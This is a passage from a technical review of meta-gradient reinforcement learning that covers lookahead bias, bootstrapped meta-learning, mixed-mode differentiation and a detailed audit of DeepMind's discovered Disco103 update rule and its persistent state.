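Extending the lookahead would not fully solve the problem, even with unlimited memory. An outer loop estimates the meta-gradient from a limited amount of play, and the estimate can have bias (an error that remains on average) or variance (scatter between estimates). *One Step at a Time* (2021) measured both on a small prediction task, with a lookahead of 40 updates as the reference, and found that bias fell and variance rose as the lookahead grew. Returns show a similar tradeoff when an agent uses more real rewards before it bootstraps.

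Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, examined another source of bias, which remains even if the lookahead covers the whole lifetime. A change in η alters the agent's parameters, and the altered agent then collects different data for its later updates. The full meta-gradient for the return G after K updates includes both effects:

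E[G × (dθ_K/dη × ∇log p(final play) + sum over j < K of dθ_j/dη × ∇log p(data_j))]

Here p is the probability that the agent, with its parameters at that point, produces the given play or data. The first term measures how η changed the final agent, treating the training data as fixed. The sum, called the sampling correction, accounts for η's effect on the data the agent collected during training. If a rule makes an agent explore more after its first update, and the agent then discovers a reward that later updates reinforce, only the sampling correction captures the rule's contribution to that discovery. Most meta-gradient systems leave out this correction, including those of Xu and colleagues and Oh and colleagues.

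Vuorio and colleagues tested the correction on slot-machine problems, where the outer loop tuned one learning rate for the early part of a lifetime and another for the late part. The outer loop found the best nearby settings with the correction but moved away from them without it, even though its lookahead covered the whole lifetime. But the corrected estimate had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than an uncorrected estimate with a lookahead of one update. The correction also becomes noisier when the agent uses more data per update, because it has to account for every episode that influenced the agent.

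When the lookahead is truncated, the correction is inaccurate, and in some cases it increased the bias. Lengthening the lookahead generally reduced the bias, but not necessarily at every step.

Vuorio and colleagues also found a mistake in earlier attempts to remove bias. Several methods had estimated how the average policy update would respond to a change in the agent's parameters. But an agent updates on the particular data it has sampled, so the meta-gradient should differentiate that update, and using the average instead adds bias.

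Evolution strategies don't need the correction, because the altered agents' results already include any effect on the data. On the slot machines, their estimates had lower variance than the corrected meta-gradient. In a grid world whose rewards swapped every 6,400 steps, evolution strategies learned quickly but then moved away from the good settings they had found. In the same grid world, the correction seemed to help meta-gradients with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones.

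Vuorio and colleagues concluded that none of these estimators was good enough to train complex rules, but they had tested them only on small problems. DiscoRL has since used meta-gradients to train a large neural-network rule.

Another solution is to keep the windows short but carry information between them. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, divide a training run into windows and update η after each one. To remove the bias from truncation, their method credits a change in performance to all the random changes made to η since the run began, not only those in the current window. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) uses this method to train neural networks that update the weights of other networks, and varies the length of the training runs. One version starts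 with short runs and gradually lengthens them.

### A target from the agent's own future

*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, by Flennerhag and colleagues, extends the lookahead without backpropagating through more updates. The outer loop uses a later version of the agent as a target, much as a value function uses later predictions. If f is the outer loss, each round has three steps:

1. The agent makes K updates with the learned rule and reaches θ_K. The outer loop keeps the information it needs to differentiate through these updates.
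2. A copy of the agent makes L − 1 more updates with the same rule, then one update that reduces the outer loss directly. This produces the target, θ̃ = θ_{K+L−1} − α∇f(θ_{K+L−1}).
3. The outer loop treats θ̃ as fixed and changes η so that θ_K would have been closer to it.

The last step is

η ← η − β∇μ(θ̃, θ_K(η))

where β is the outer learning rate, ∇ is the derivative with respect to η, and μ is the matching loss, a measure of the difference between the two agents. Flennerhag and colleagues mostly used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their policies. The rule thus learns to achieve in K updates what would otherwise take K + L. The outer loop doesn't differentiate through the extra L updates, so it doesn't need to store their intermediate results.

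An ordinary meta-gradient is a special case. Let L = 1, let μ be the squared distance between the parameters, and make the target θ̃ = θ_K − ½∇f(θ_K). Then

∇μ = −2(θ̃ − θ_K) × dθ_K/dη = ∇f(θ_K) × dθ_K/dη

which is the chain rule from the background section. In the toy example with η = 1, one update takes the agent to 0.1, where the slope of the outer loss is −2.9. The target is 0.1 + 1.45 = 1.55, and the gradient of the matching loss is −2 × 1.45 × 0.1 = −0.29, the same as before.

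The final update on the outer loss keeps the target tied to the outer objective. Suppose instead that all the target updates used the learned rule. With η = 1, the agent in the toy example is at 0.1 after one update and at 0.65 after ten. Reaching 0.65 in one update would require η = 6.5. But with η = 6.5 the agent would be at about 4.2 after ten updates, so the target would have moved further away, and η would keep rising, unaffected by the number 3.

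A single corrective update is not always enough. With L = 10 and a step size of 0.1 for the corrective update, η would still grow without limit if every round in the toy example restarted from θ = 0. If the agent instead continued from its current position, η would settle at 3, provided the outer loop changed η slowly. Bootstrapping therefore works best when the agent's future under the current rule is already a reasonable guide.

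Flennerhag and colleagues proved that, with small steps and no noise, the outer loss after K updates falls if an ordinary meta-gradient step would also bring the agent closer to the target. More distant targets can produce larger improvements, but they are less likely to lie in a useful direction. The theorem covers only performance after K updates, so the evidence that bootstrapping helps in the longer term comes from experiments.

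#### Exploration in a changing grid world

In a 5 × 5 grid, an agent without memory collected red and blue squares, one colour worth 1 and the other −1. The colours swapped values every 100,000 steps. After each swap, the agent had to explore again before settling on the better colour. A small network set the weight of the agent's entropy bonus, using the average rewards from the agent's ten most recent stretches of play.

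With ordinary meta-gradients, the outer loop steadily reduced exploration until the agent could no longer adapt. Flennerhag and colleagues prevented this by adding an entropy bonus to the outer objective, but longer lookaheads did not clearly help. Bootstrapping with K = 1 and L = 1 also reduced exploration too far. With L = 7, the network learned to raise exploration after a swap and lower it later, without an entropy bonus in the outer objective. Very long lookaheads slowed adaptation. When the target used the learned rule for every update, the entropy weight rose to its maximum and performance collapsed, through the same kind of feedback as in the toy example.

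Bootstrapping could also tune the probability that a Q-learning agent takes a random action, which is often fixed. Ordinary meta-gradients can't easily tune this probability because it affects how the agent acts but does not appear in its update rule, so there is no derivative to trace through the update. Flennerhag and colleagues instead matched the agent's policy to that of a later agent, and the learned probabilities did better than the best fixed one.

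#### Where the Atari gain came from

Most of the improvement that bootstrapping brought to STACX on Atari had nothing to do with a longer lookahead:

| Outer objective | Median score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-gradient (STACX) | about 350% |
| Bootstrapped, L = 1, matching the policy | about 500% |
| Bootstrapped, L = 1, matching the policy and values | about 520% |
| Bootstrapped, L = 4, matching the policy and values | about 610% |

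With L = 1, the agent, its data and the outer gradient were the same as in STACX. Flennerhag and colleagues attribute about 45% of the total gain to producing the target with RMSProp (an optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately), about 25% to the matching loss and about 30% to the larger L. RMSProp and the matching loss make the meta-gradient better behaved, which helps even when the lookahead stays the same.

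Raising K to 2 instead generally lowered the scores. The extra updates used stored data from older policies. With a larger K, the agent itself made those updates, but with a larger L, only the temporary copy made them, so poor data did less damage. The target with K = 1 and L = 1 made training 20% slower, but K = 1 with L = 3 was much faster than an ordinary meta-gradient with K = 4.

### Rules that take the remaining time into account

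A good learning strategy depends on how much time is left, as the best reward did in Sorg's fish example. Exploration is worthwhile early in a long lifetime but not near its end. LPG receives no information about time, so it can't adapt to a particular lifetime. Jackson and colleagues gave it two more inputs. After n steps of an N-step lifetime, these are n/N, the fraction already used, and log N.

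They trained this rule with evolution strategies, scoring agents only at the end of their lifetimes. Environments with larger rewards could have dominated the results, so they tested each pair of opposite changes to η in the same environment and recorded only which did better. This also made training more stable, which may be one reason evolution strategies worked better here than in Vuorio and colleagues' grid world.

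On grid worlds not used in discovery, the new rule achieved a higher final return than LPG at every lifetime length tested. In one task with sparse rewards, it reached the maximum in an eighth of the steps LPG needed. Jackson and colleagues trained both rules with evolution strategies for this comparison, so the gain came from the information about time. Adding a hand-designed learning-rate schedule to LPG made no significant difference.

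Agents with longer lifetimes kept their policies random for longer. At any given step they usually scored lower than agents with shorter lifetimes, but their final scores were higher. A short lookahead discourages accepting lower scores early in exchange for higher scores later.

Jackson and colleagues then gave the same inputs to a rule trained with truncated meta-gradients. It produced lower returns at every lifetime length. The size of its updates changed with n/N, so the rule used some information about time, but the schedule was almost the same for short and long lifetimes. The inputs alone were not enough, because the outer loop also had to measure the delayed benefits of exploring. But the experiment compared two complete training methods, so it doesn't prove that truncation was the only cause.

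Jackson and colleagues also tested Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), a more constrained rule that learns how strongly to discourage large changes to the policy. With n/N as an input, the rule changed over a lifetime. Early on, it reinforced actions that turned out better than expected without limiting the change, but it undid large reductions in the probability of actions that turned out worse. It also tended to keep the policy random. By the end, all three tendencies had reversed, which they describe as a shift from optimism to pessimism.

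The outer loop trained this rule only on a simplified version of Space Invaders, but the rule beat both PPO and the original LPO overall on other simplified Atari games and simulated robots, in tests with three runs each. It often overtook PPO only near the end of training. The inner objective of such a rule changes over a lifetime, and someone has to set the length of that lifetime in advance.

### Making each traced update cheaper

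Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, kept exact meta-gradients and reduced their cost.

An inner update usually contains a gradient, so differentiating through it involves second derivatives. These form a matrix H, the Hessian, with a row and a column for every weight in the agent. Software never builds this matrix, but for each update it has to multiply a vector by it. There are two main ways to calculate such derivatives:

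- Reverse mode, or backpropagation, runs a calculation forwards, stores the intermediate results and works back through them. One pass gives the derivatives of a single output, such as a loss, with respect to every input.
- Forward mode carries derivatives along as the calculation runs. It doesn't have to store intermediate results for a backward pass, but each pass covers only one direction of change in the inputs.

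Using forward mode for the whole meta-gradient would require a separate pass for every meta-parameter, which is impractical for a neural-network rule. Standard software therefore uses reverse mode twice, once to compute the agent's gradient and again to differentiate through it. Kemaev and colleagues kept reverse mode for tracing the sequence of updates but used forward mode for the multiplications by H. This works because H is symmetric, so the product is the same whether the vector is on the left or the right of H, and forward mode is suited to computing it with the vector on the right. The resulting meta-gradient is the same as the one from using reverse mode twice, with no approximation.

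Experiments with the MixFlow-MG method used language models and lookaheads of two to eight updates. The outer loop learned the learning rates, the initial weights or the importance of each training example. In 80% of the configurations, the method cut working memory by about 75%, and the largest reductions exceeded 90%. Training steps took up to 25% less time, with a median reduction of 12%. For the largest models, working memory fell about 10-fold on GPUs and 23- to 25-fold on TPUs.

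On GPUs, much of the memory saving also depended on storing the inner gradients instead of recalculating them. For a model with 489 million parameters, peak memory fell from 180 to 175 gigabytes with mixed-mode differentiation alone, and to 55 with both changes. On a TPU, mixed-mode differentiation alone reduced peak memory from 124 to 44 gigabytes.

These savings don't apply to the copies of the agent's weights and optimiser state that the computer keeps for every traced update. Counting these copies, total peak memory fell only four- to six-fold in the tests on the largest models. Kemaev and colleagues describe further ways to reduce the memory the copies use, such as dividing them among several processors. The amount of computation still grows in proportion to the lookahead.

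DiscoRL's designers used mixed-mode differentiation, but each meta-gradient still covered only a small part of an agent's lifetime, which Gaspard notes lasted 20 million to 200 million steps during discovery.

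## DiscoRL: a large-scale discovered rule and what an audit of it found

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed DiscoRL by applying the approach of Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) on a far larger scale. Oh and colleagues discovered LPG on 15 toy environments, and the agents it trained performed worse than standard algorithms on Atari. For DiscoRL, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used up to 103 video games and 3D tasks. According to their project page, the resulting rules outperform or compete with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks.

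The team also released its code and the weights of the larger rule, Disco103, so other researchers can train new agents with the rule and alter its internal state while it runs.

### What the agent predicts and where the targets come from

Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, audited the released rule. The agents it trains have four kinds of output:

- a policy
- a vector of 600 numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning
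- outputs that depend on which action the agent takes next, including more unlabelled predictions and an auxiliary prediction about the policy
- a value estimate

The rule is a neural network, which Oh and colleagues call the meta-network. Its inputs include the agent's rewards and predictions, and it produces targets for the policy and the unlabelled predictions. The value estimate has a conventional target, a bootstrapped return calculated with Retrace, which corrects for experience gathered under older policies. LPG had no value estimate, so DiscoRL is more hand-designed in this respect.

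The meta-network contains two recurrent networks. One has 256 units and processes each stretch of experience, as LPG's LSTM did. The other has 128 units and carries its state from one round of training to the next, throughout the agent's lifetime. If r is this persistent state, one round of training is

(targets, r′) = U(experience, r, η)

θ′ = θ after a step towards the targets

When someone uses the finished rule, its weights η stay fixed but r keeps changing, so the same experience can lead to different targets depending on what happened earlier in the agent's lifetime. Jackson and colleagues had to give LPG the agent's age as an extra input, but a persistent state could in principle track age, the typical size of rewards, or anything else that affects how an agent should learn. Disco103 has 754,778 weights, far too many for a person to work out what the state does by inspecting them,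 so Luo changed the state and observed the effect on learning.

### Discovery on 57 games, then on 103

The meta-network starts with random weights, and many agents train with it in parallel, each in its own environment. As with LPG, the outer loop adjusts the shared rule by meta-gradient. According to Gaspard, each agent's lifetime was 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps.

Oh and colleagues produced two rules in this way:

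| Rule | Environments used for discovery | Unseen environments used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The same games, plus ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of 30 tasks in 3D worlds. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game played on a grid of text symbols, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

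Oh and colleagues report that the rules performed well in unseen environments with very different observations and actions, and with agents that had many more parameters and much more data than those used for discovery. Performance also rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments used for discovery, and with the total experience. Disco103's discovery included ProcGen and DMLab-30, so evidence that it transfers to new kinds of environment has to come from Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, or from tests by other people. In one such test, with small agents and short training, Disco103 beat DQN on only two of six tasks.

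Gaspard and Luo both report that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPUv3 cores, or about 123,000 core-hours. The earlier LPG took about 24 hours on 16 cores, or 384 core-hours. Disco103 therefore used about 320 times as many core-hours, although the processors may not have been equally fast.

Experience grew less than computation. Gaspard puts Disco57's best version at about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total, compared with about 10 billion for LPG. That is only 3 to 30 full lifetimes per game. Much of the extra computation went into larger agents that learn from images, and into differentiating through their updates. To make this feasible, the team combined mixed-mode differentiation with other ways to save memory, such as storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest.

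### What the unlabelled predictions track

Oh and colleagues found that the discovered predictions identify important features of upcoming events on moderate timescales, such as large rewards and the future entropy of the agent's policy.

An ordinary value function doesn't separate out large rewards or future policy entropy. With no discounting, ten rewards of 0.1 have the same value as a single reward of 1, although only the second case contains a large reward. Two states can also have the same value but differ greatly in policy entropy a few steps later, which measures how undecided the agent will be. If the agent will choose among four actions with equal probability, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it will choose one action with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17.

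A rule could use such information, for example, to make larger changes to the policy before moments when the agent is still undecided. But finding the information in the predictions does not show that the rule uses it. The regression on LPG's predictions had the same limitation. According to Luo, these analyses also concerned Disco57, so the predictions of Disco103 might mean something different.

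Luo provides better evidence that the predictions matter by training agents without them. Luo set the weights of the auxiliary losses to zero, so agents still learned the policy and the value estimate but not the unlabelled predictions or the auxiliary policy prediction. The agents played Catch, the paddle game from the FRODO tests, on a small grid and a larger one. In two of the three versions, the task changed halfway through training.

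The table gives final scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play. Each score is an average over the middle of 18 runs with different random seeds, leaving out the best and worst. Luo calculated the difference within each pair of runs before averaging, so the average difference may not equal the difference between the two scores. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Grid | Task | With auxiliary losses | Without them | Paired difference |
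|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | No change | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.000 (−0.005 to 0.002) |
| 8 × 8 | Controls reversed | 0.965 | 0.958 | −0.010 (−0.037 to 0.052) |
| 8 × 8 | Reward moved | 1.000 | 0.980 | −0.020 (−0.027 to −0.015) |
| 16 × 16 | No change | 0.990 | 0.221 | −0.764 (−0.949 to −0.508) |
| 16 × 16 | Controls reversed | 0.905 | 0.157 | −0.716 (−0.880 to −0.492) |
| 16 × 16 | Reward moved | 0.947 | 0.528 | −0.428 (−0.645 to −0.237) |

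On the small grid, agents hardly needed the auxiliary losses and adapted faster without them. Without these losses, average scores after the change were 0.062 higher when the controls were reversed and 0.125 higher when the reward moved. On the larger grid, most agents without the auxiliary losses failed to learn the task at all.

The large loss may have occurred because the predictions supply information that the rule needs when rewards are further away. Alternatively, the untrained predictions may have disrupted the rule, which still received them as inputs but had never encountered such inputs during discovery. Luo also removed all the auxiliary losses together, so the result does not show which predictions mattered.

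### Reward scale and the persistent state

The main part of Luo's audit concerns the rule's persistent state. Luo kept the rule's weights fixed and compared ordinary agents, whose state carried over between rounds of training, with agents whose state was reset to zero after every round. With the reset, the rule could still process each stretch of experience, but it had no memory of earlier rounds. The agents' own weights kept updating in both cases.

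One question was whether the state helps an agent cope with unfamiliar reward sizes. Multiplying every reward in a game by 1,000 or by 0.001 does not change which policy is best, but it changes the numbers that enter the update. Luo trained agents on three versions of Catch with seven reward multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000, using 12 seeds for each combination. Every run lasted 116,000 steps. The score removes the multiplier a again:

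S = (return/a − random return)/(best return − random return)

Disco103 also normalises the agent's advantages and value errors using running averages of their size. An advantage is how much better an action turned out than expected. Because these averages carry information about reward size, Luo held them at their early values in some runs. The table shows the results for the basic version of Catch.

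| Reward multiplier | Live state | State pinned to zero | Live state, running averages held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.828 (0.553 to 0.931) | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.009) | 0.005 (−0.003 to 0.011) |
| 0.01 | 0.977 (0.956 to 0.992) | 0.012 (0.001 to 0.021) | 0.012 (0.003 to 0.296) |
| 0.1 | 0.976 (0.944 to 0.991) | 0.176 (0.007 to 0.555) | 0.996 (0.993 to 0.998) |
| 1 | 0.994 (0.985 to 0.999) | 0.991 (0.985 to 0.995) | 0.999 (0.998 to 1.000) |
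| 1,000 | 0.996 (0.992 to 0.998) | 0.995 (0.989 to 0.997) | 0.999 (0.998 to 0.999) |

Luo counted a multiplier as usable if the score was at least 0.8. The usable range was 0.001 to 1,000 (six powers of ten) with a live state and 1 to 1,000 (three powers of ten) with the state pinned to zero. The interval for this difference of three powers of ten, adjusted for the number of comparisons, is two to three. The result was the same on a version of Catch with more frequent rewards. On a version with longer episodes, the range was three powers of ten with a live state and two with the state pinned to zero.

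The full range of six powers of ten is less certain than the difference between live agents and agents with the state pinned to zero. At a multiplier of 0.001, the live agents scored only just above the threshold, and the interval for their score extends well below it. In a later experiment, Luo trained live agents under the same conditions on different hardware, and they scored 0.679 (0.345 to 0.905), which would have failed the test. That experiment had no pinned agents, but its live agents still scored far above the 0.004 that pinned agents reached in the first experiment.

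#### Possible explanations for the effect

The state's contribution could have depended on how Disco103 represents values. The agent spreads its value estimate over 601 points, spaced one apart from −300 to 300, after compressing it with

f(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

A value of 1,000 becomes about 31.6, and a value of 1 becomes about 0.415. The target for a value of 1 therefore has a weight of 0.585 on the point at 0 and 0.415 on the point at 1. For a value of 0.001, the weight on the point at 1 is only 0.0005, so the target is almost the same as for a value of 0.

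Luo repeated the test with a narrower range of points and with no compression. At a multiplier of 0.001, the live agents outscored the pinned ones by 0.82 with the standard representation, 0.96 with the narrower range and 0.93 without compression. All three intervals were above zero, so the benefit of the state did not depend on this way of representing values.

The agents' final state contains information about reward size. Among 84 live agents trained on Catch, differences between reward multipliers accounted for about 99% of the variation in the recurrent network's cell state, one of the two parts of the persistent state. Differences between seeds with the same multiplier accounted for only 1%. Luo altered particular directions in the state to find which part mattered, but the intervals for all eight comparisons included zero. Only changes to the whole state had a clear effect.

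For comparison, Luo tested A2C with PopArt, a hand-designed method that rescales values as it learns. At a multiplier of 1,000, PopArt raised A2C's score from 0.002 to 0.996. At 0.001, A2C scored close to zero with or without PopArt, whereas live Disco103 agents could usually learn.

#### Effects at ordinary reward sizes

The state sometimes mattered even when Luo left the rewards unchanged. On Catch with a 24 × 24 grid and 1.16 million steps, live agents reached 0.974 and pinned agents 0.790, a paired difference of 0.183 (0.139 to 0.247) over 12 seeds. Agents whose state stopped changing after 400 rounds of training, about 2% of the run, reached 0.951, so most of the benefit came from what the state had accumulated by then.

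Results on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, varied by game. In Breakout, live and pinned agents both kept at least 80% of their normal performance at every reward multiplier from 0.01 to 100. In Freeway, even with ordinary rewards, pinned agents collected only about 0.0001 per step, against 0.0096 for live agents. But the live Freeway agents also did badly when Luo made the rewards smaller, so a live state does not guarantee that Disco103 will work at every reward size.

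### Moving the state from one agent to another

Luo then copied the persistent state of one agent, the donor, into a new agent with fresh weights and no stored experience. The donor had trained on Catch for 400 rounds with rewards multiplied by either 0.001 or 1,000. In some runs, the copied state could change as the new agent learned. In others, Luo restored the donor's state after every round.

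The table gives scores for new agents with rewards multiplied by 0.001, with 12 seeds per cell.

| State given to the new agent | Free to change | Restored after every round |
|---|---|---|
| From a donor with the same reward scale | 0.897 (0.690 to 0.982) | 0.933 (0.700 to 0.982) |
| From a donor with rewards a million times larger | 0.531 (0.201 to 0.868) | 0.017 (0.004 to 0.068) |
| Random | 0.684 (0.319 to 0.914) | 0.445 (0.160 to 0.677) |

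A mismatched state made learning almost impossible when the new agent could not revise it. When the state was free to change, some of the new agents recovered. To measure how much harm came from preventing revision, Luo compared the cost of mismatch in the two columns:

(matched − mismatched, when restored) − (matched − mismatched, when free to change)

This effect was 0.393 when calculated within each seed and then averaged over the middle half of the seeds. The adjusted interval was 0.079 to 0.861, so the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large. For new agents with rewards multiplied by 1,000, the same calculation gave 0.002 (−0.008 to 0.009), and every kind of state led to a score above 0.99.

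A state that never changes is not necessarily harmful. Agents that kept a matched donor's state throughout scored 0.933 on average, against 0.679 for agents that started from zero and built up their own. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance, but it would make sense if the state mainly encodes how large rewards are, because a matched state holds that information from the start and a new agent has to build it up.

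This kind of memory makes it harder to say what a frozen rule does, because the rule's behaviour depends on its state as well as its weights, and its state depends on what the agent has experienced. Disco103 had the same weights in all these runs, yet agents on the same task with the same rewards either learned it well or learned nothing.

### Adapting to change, and an unfair comparison with DQN

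A persistent state might also help an agent adapt when its environment changes. Luo trained agents on the small Catch grid for 87,000 steps, then either reversed the controls or moved the reward and trained them for another 87,000. At first, Disco103 appeared to adapt much better than DQN, which learns from a large store of past experience.

The advantage came largely from the size of this store. DQN's held 100,000 steps, so when the task changed it still contained everything the agent had done. Halfway through the remaining training, 56,500 of the 100,000 stored steps still came from the old task. Disco103's store held only 28,672 steps (1,024 stretches of 28), so it replaced its old data much sooner.

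Luo therefore repeated the test with two other versions of DQN. One had a store of 28,672 steps, and the other had a larger store but emptied it when the change occurred. The table gives Disco103's average score after the change minus DQN's, over 18 seeds, with adjusted intervals.

| Change | DQN with 100,000 steps | DQN with 28,672 steps | DQN with emptied store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls reversed | +0.516 (0.427 to 0.584) | −0.090 (−0.175 to −0.030) | −0.315 (−0.403 to −0.253) |
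| Reward moved | +0.484 (0.440 to 0.516) | +0.070 (0.030 to 0.125) | −0.090 (−0.151 to −0.042) |

With equal storage, DQN adapted better than Disco103 to reversed controls and slightly worse to a moved reward. When its store was emptied at the task change, DQN did better in both cases. The equal-storage comparison is fairer, because emptying the store requires knowing when the task has changed, and Disco103 lacked that information.

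The persistent state contributed little to adaptation. Luo froze the state of some agents well before the controls were reversed. These agents averaged 0.553 after the reversal, compared with 0.563 for agents whose state was not frozen.

On MinAtar Breakout, Disco103 agents were far ahead of A2C and PPO agents before Luo reversed the controls, and they still finished ahead, with a return of 8.8 against 5.2 for A2C and 5.3 for PPO. But they lost a larger share of their return. Disco103 agents finished about 29% lower with reversed controls than with unchanged controls, compared with drops of about 8% for A2C and 9% for PPO.

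After agents had learned to pursue the rewarded outcome in Catch, Luo also reversed which outcome earned a reward. Disco103 agents learned to pursue the newly rewarded outcome, and their final score averaged a perfect 1.000 over 12 seeds. In this task, the rule trained agents towards whichever outcome was currently rewarded.

### Exploration

Luo tested exploration with DeepSea, a grid in which an agent must make the correct choice at every step to reach a single reward. Each correct step carries a small penalty, so an agent that has not yet found the reward has an incentive to stop looking. The number of steps, called the depth, sets the difficulty.

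Disco103 solved the task in 12 of 15 runs at a depth of 12, while A2C and DQN each solved it in 11. Disco103 solved it in two runs at a depth of 14 and in none at 16. PPO solved it in most runs only at a depth of 8. Adding an entropy bonus, which encourages a more random policy, did not help Disco103 solve deeper grids.

A separate experiment recorded whether agents ever reached the reward within 12,000 episodes:

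| Depth | Disco103 | A2C | DQN | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 100 of 100 |
| 14 | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 75 of 100 |
| 16 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 32 of 100 |

Disco103 agents found the reward less often than agents that acted at random, presumably because they learned to avoid the small penalties before they had come across the reward. DQN also found the reward less often than random agents at every depth, and A2C did about as well as random agents. The weakness is therefore not specific to discovered rules, although an outer loop with a short lookahead could produce this kind of weakness.

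### Pong, OPEN and the reach of the audit

Luo's attempt to extend the audit to a full Atari game failed. The 30 runs of Pong covered live and pinned states at three reward scales, with five seeds for each combination. Every agent stayed near the lowest possible score, and none improved by as much as two points over its starting level. Luo fed 18 test images to the agents' networks after a million steps and found that no unit in the first layer responded to any of them. A network in this condition can't distinguish between screens, so comparing live and pinned states could not have revealed anything.

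These failures are weak evidence about Disco103 itself, which Oh and colleagues discovered partly on Atari. According to Gaspard, the original Atari evaluations ran for 200 million steps per agent and used a large network suited to images. Luo's smaller network, its training settings or the much shorter runs may have caused the failures. But because of them, the audit has no results for the persistent state on any of the games used for discovery.

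Luo also applied the method to OPEN, a learned optimiser from 2024 that also has a recurrent state. OPEN keeps PPO's hand-designed objective and learns only how to turn its gradients into changes in the agent's weights. Luo compared live and zeroed states on MinAtar Breakout and Freeway at three reward scales, with eight seeds each. Only one of the six comparisons had an interval above zero. In Breakout with rewards multiplied by 10, the live state added 0.0015 reward per step (0.0006 to 0.0023), about 4% of what the agents had learned to earn. A persistent state is therefore not equally important to every learned rule, although these results are hard to compare directly with those from Catch because the tasks differ.

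Some results also depended on small details of the software. Luo rewrote Disco103 in a different programming framework and checked that the two versions gave nearly identical outputs. Retrace multiplies a series of coefficients, and an earlier version of Luo's code took each one from the wrong step. On the 24 × 24 Catch grid, that version put Disco103 0.39 behind A2C, but with the correct steps the gap was 0.017. Luo used the corrected code for the main experiments. Still, it would be useful for someone else to repeat the audit, because the correction changed the result so much and Luo is the only author.

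The audit also tested the rule's memory rather than its objective. Luo always measured success by the score the task's designer had chosen, and the experiments show when the persistent state helps or hinders an agent in reaching it. To learn what Disco103 itself optimises, a researcher would need situations in which the rule could push an agent towards something other than reward, and would have to check which one the agent pursued. The Catch experiment with reversed rewards comes closest to such a test, but Catch has only two simple outcomes.

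### Disco103 with a partner that is also learning

Oh and colleagues discovered Disco103 using agents that learned alone. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used the same rule in cooperative tasks, where the other agent also changes. They compared it mainly with MAPPO, a version of PPO for groups of agents. In three simple multi-agent games with eight seeds each, Disco103 had a lower average return than MAPPO in all 24 comparisons.

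In one longer task, two agents fly in formation and one can shelter the other from the wind. The partner learned either from its flights with the Disco103 agent or from a separate copy of the task. Luo and Li varied the shelter's strength, with 12 seeds per setting. The Disco103 team's average return during training stayed between 0.297 and 0.322 when the partner learned from their joint flights, but when the partner learned separately, it fell from −0.172 to −0.490 as the shelter became stronger. MAPPO depended much less on how its partner learned.

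Luo and Li describe this as a law of physical coupling because the gap grew in proportion to the strength of the shelter. But the gap was already nearly 0.5 with no shelter, so physical coupling accounts for only part of it.

In a navigation task, Disco103's team return was 1.10 lower than MAPPO's after 131,000 steps and 0.087 higher (0.013 to 0.160) after a million. However, Disco103's teams still brought every agent to its goal in only 68% of episodes, compared with 95% for MAPPO.

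The results in Overcooked, a game about preparing soup in a small shared kitchen, are harder to interpret. With their training partners, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 and Disco103 agents scored 2.8. With ten unfamiliar partners, MAPPO agents scored 3.0 and Disco103 agents scored 10.0. MAPPO agents spent 28% of the time blocking or colliding with these unfamiliar partners, compared with 13% for Disco103 agents. Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO had learned rigid habits, while Disco103 had remained flexible.

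Before any training, however, agents of both kinds scored about 13 with the same unfamiliar partners, some of which could make soup on their own. Training lowered this score by 9.8 for MAPPO and by 3.4 for Disco103. The Disco103 agents had therefore also become worse at playing with unfamiliar partners, and their score may have fallen less mainly because they had learned less.

Luo and Li also report that the unlabelled predictions had an entropy of 8.485 throughout training with a partner. They describe this as almost the maximum for 600 categories and infer that the predictions had lost most of their detail. But the maximum entropy for 600 categories is ln 600, or about 6.40, so the figure can't be what they describe. In another experiment, which does not depend on this measurement, they removed the auxiliary loss, and the agents' policies became less random too early in training, with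 an entropy lower by 0.228. Training the predictions therefore appears to help keep the policy from settling too soon, even if they carry little information about a changing partner.

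## How the training environments limit a discovered rule

An outer loop can improve a rule only on problems that occur in its training environments. Several researchers have varied only these environments in the discovery procedure, and the resulting rules differed in how well they worked in other environments.

A frozen rule may have to work with a new task, a new agent architecture, a longer lifetime or a new reward scale. Many tests change several of these at once. When Jackson and colleagues moved rules from grid worlds to Atari, for example, the agent changed from a table to a convolutional network, and its lifetime grew from 2,500 training steps to 100,000. If a rule does badly in such a test, the score doesn't show which change was responsible.

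### More grid worlds or better ones

Oh and colleagues found that Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) transferred better to Atari when they used more toy environments to discover it. To separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of their type, Jackson and colleagues used a generator that varies a grid world's size, walls, starting position, episode length and objects. They discovered LPG rules on random sets of up to 1,024 grid worlds and tested the rules on four MinAtar games.

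Scores rose with the number of grid worlds, and the trend was statistically significant on three of the four games. However, five grid worlds that Oh and colleagues had designed by hand worked better overall than 64 random ones, and better than 1,024 on the game Asterix.

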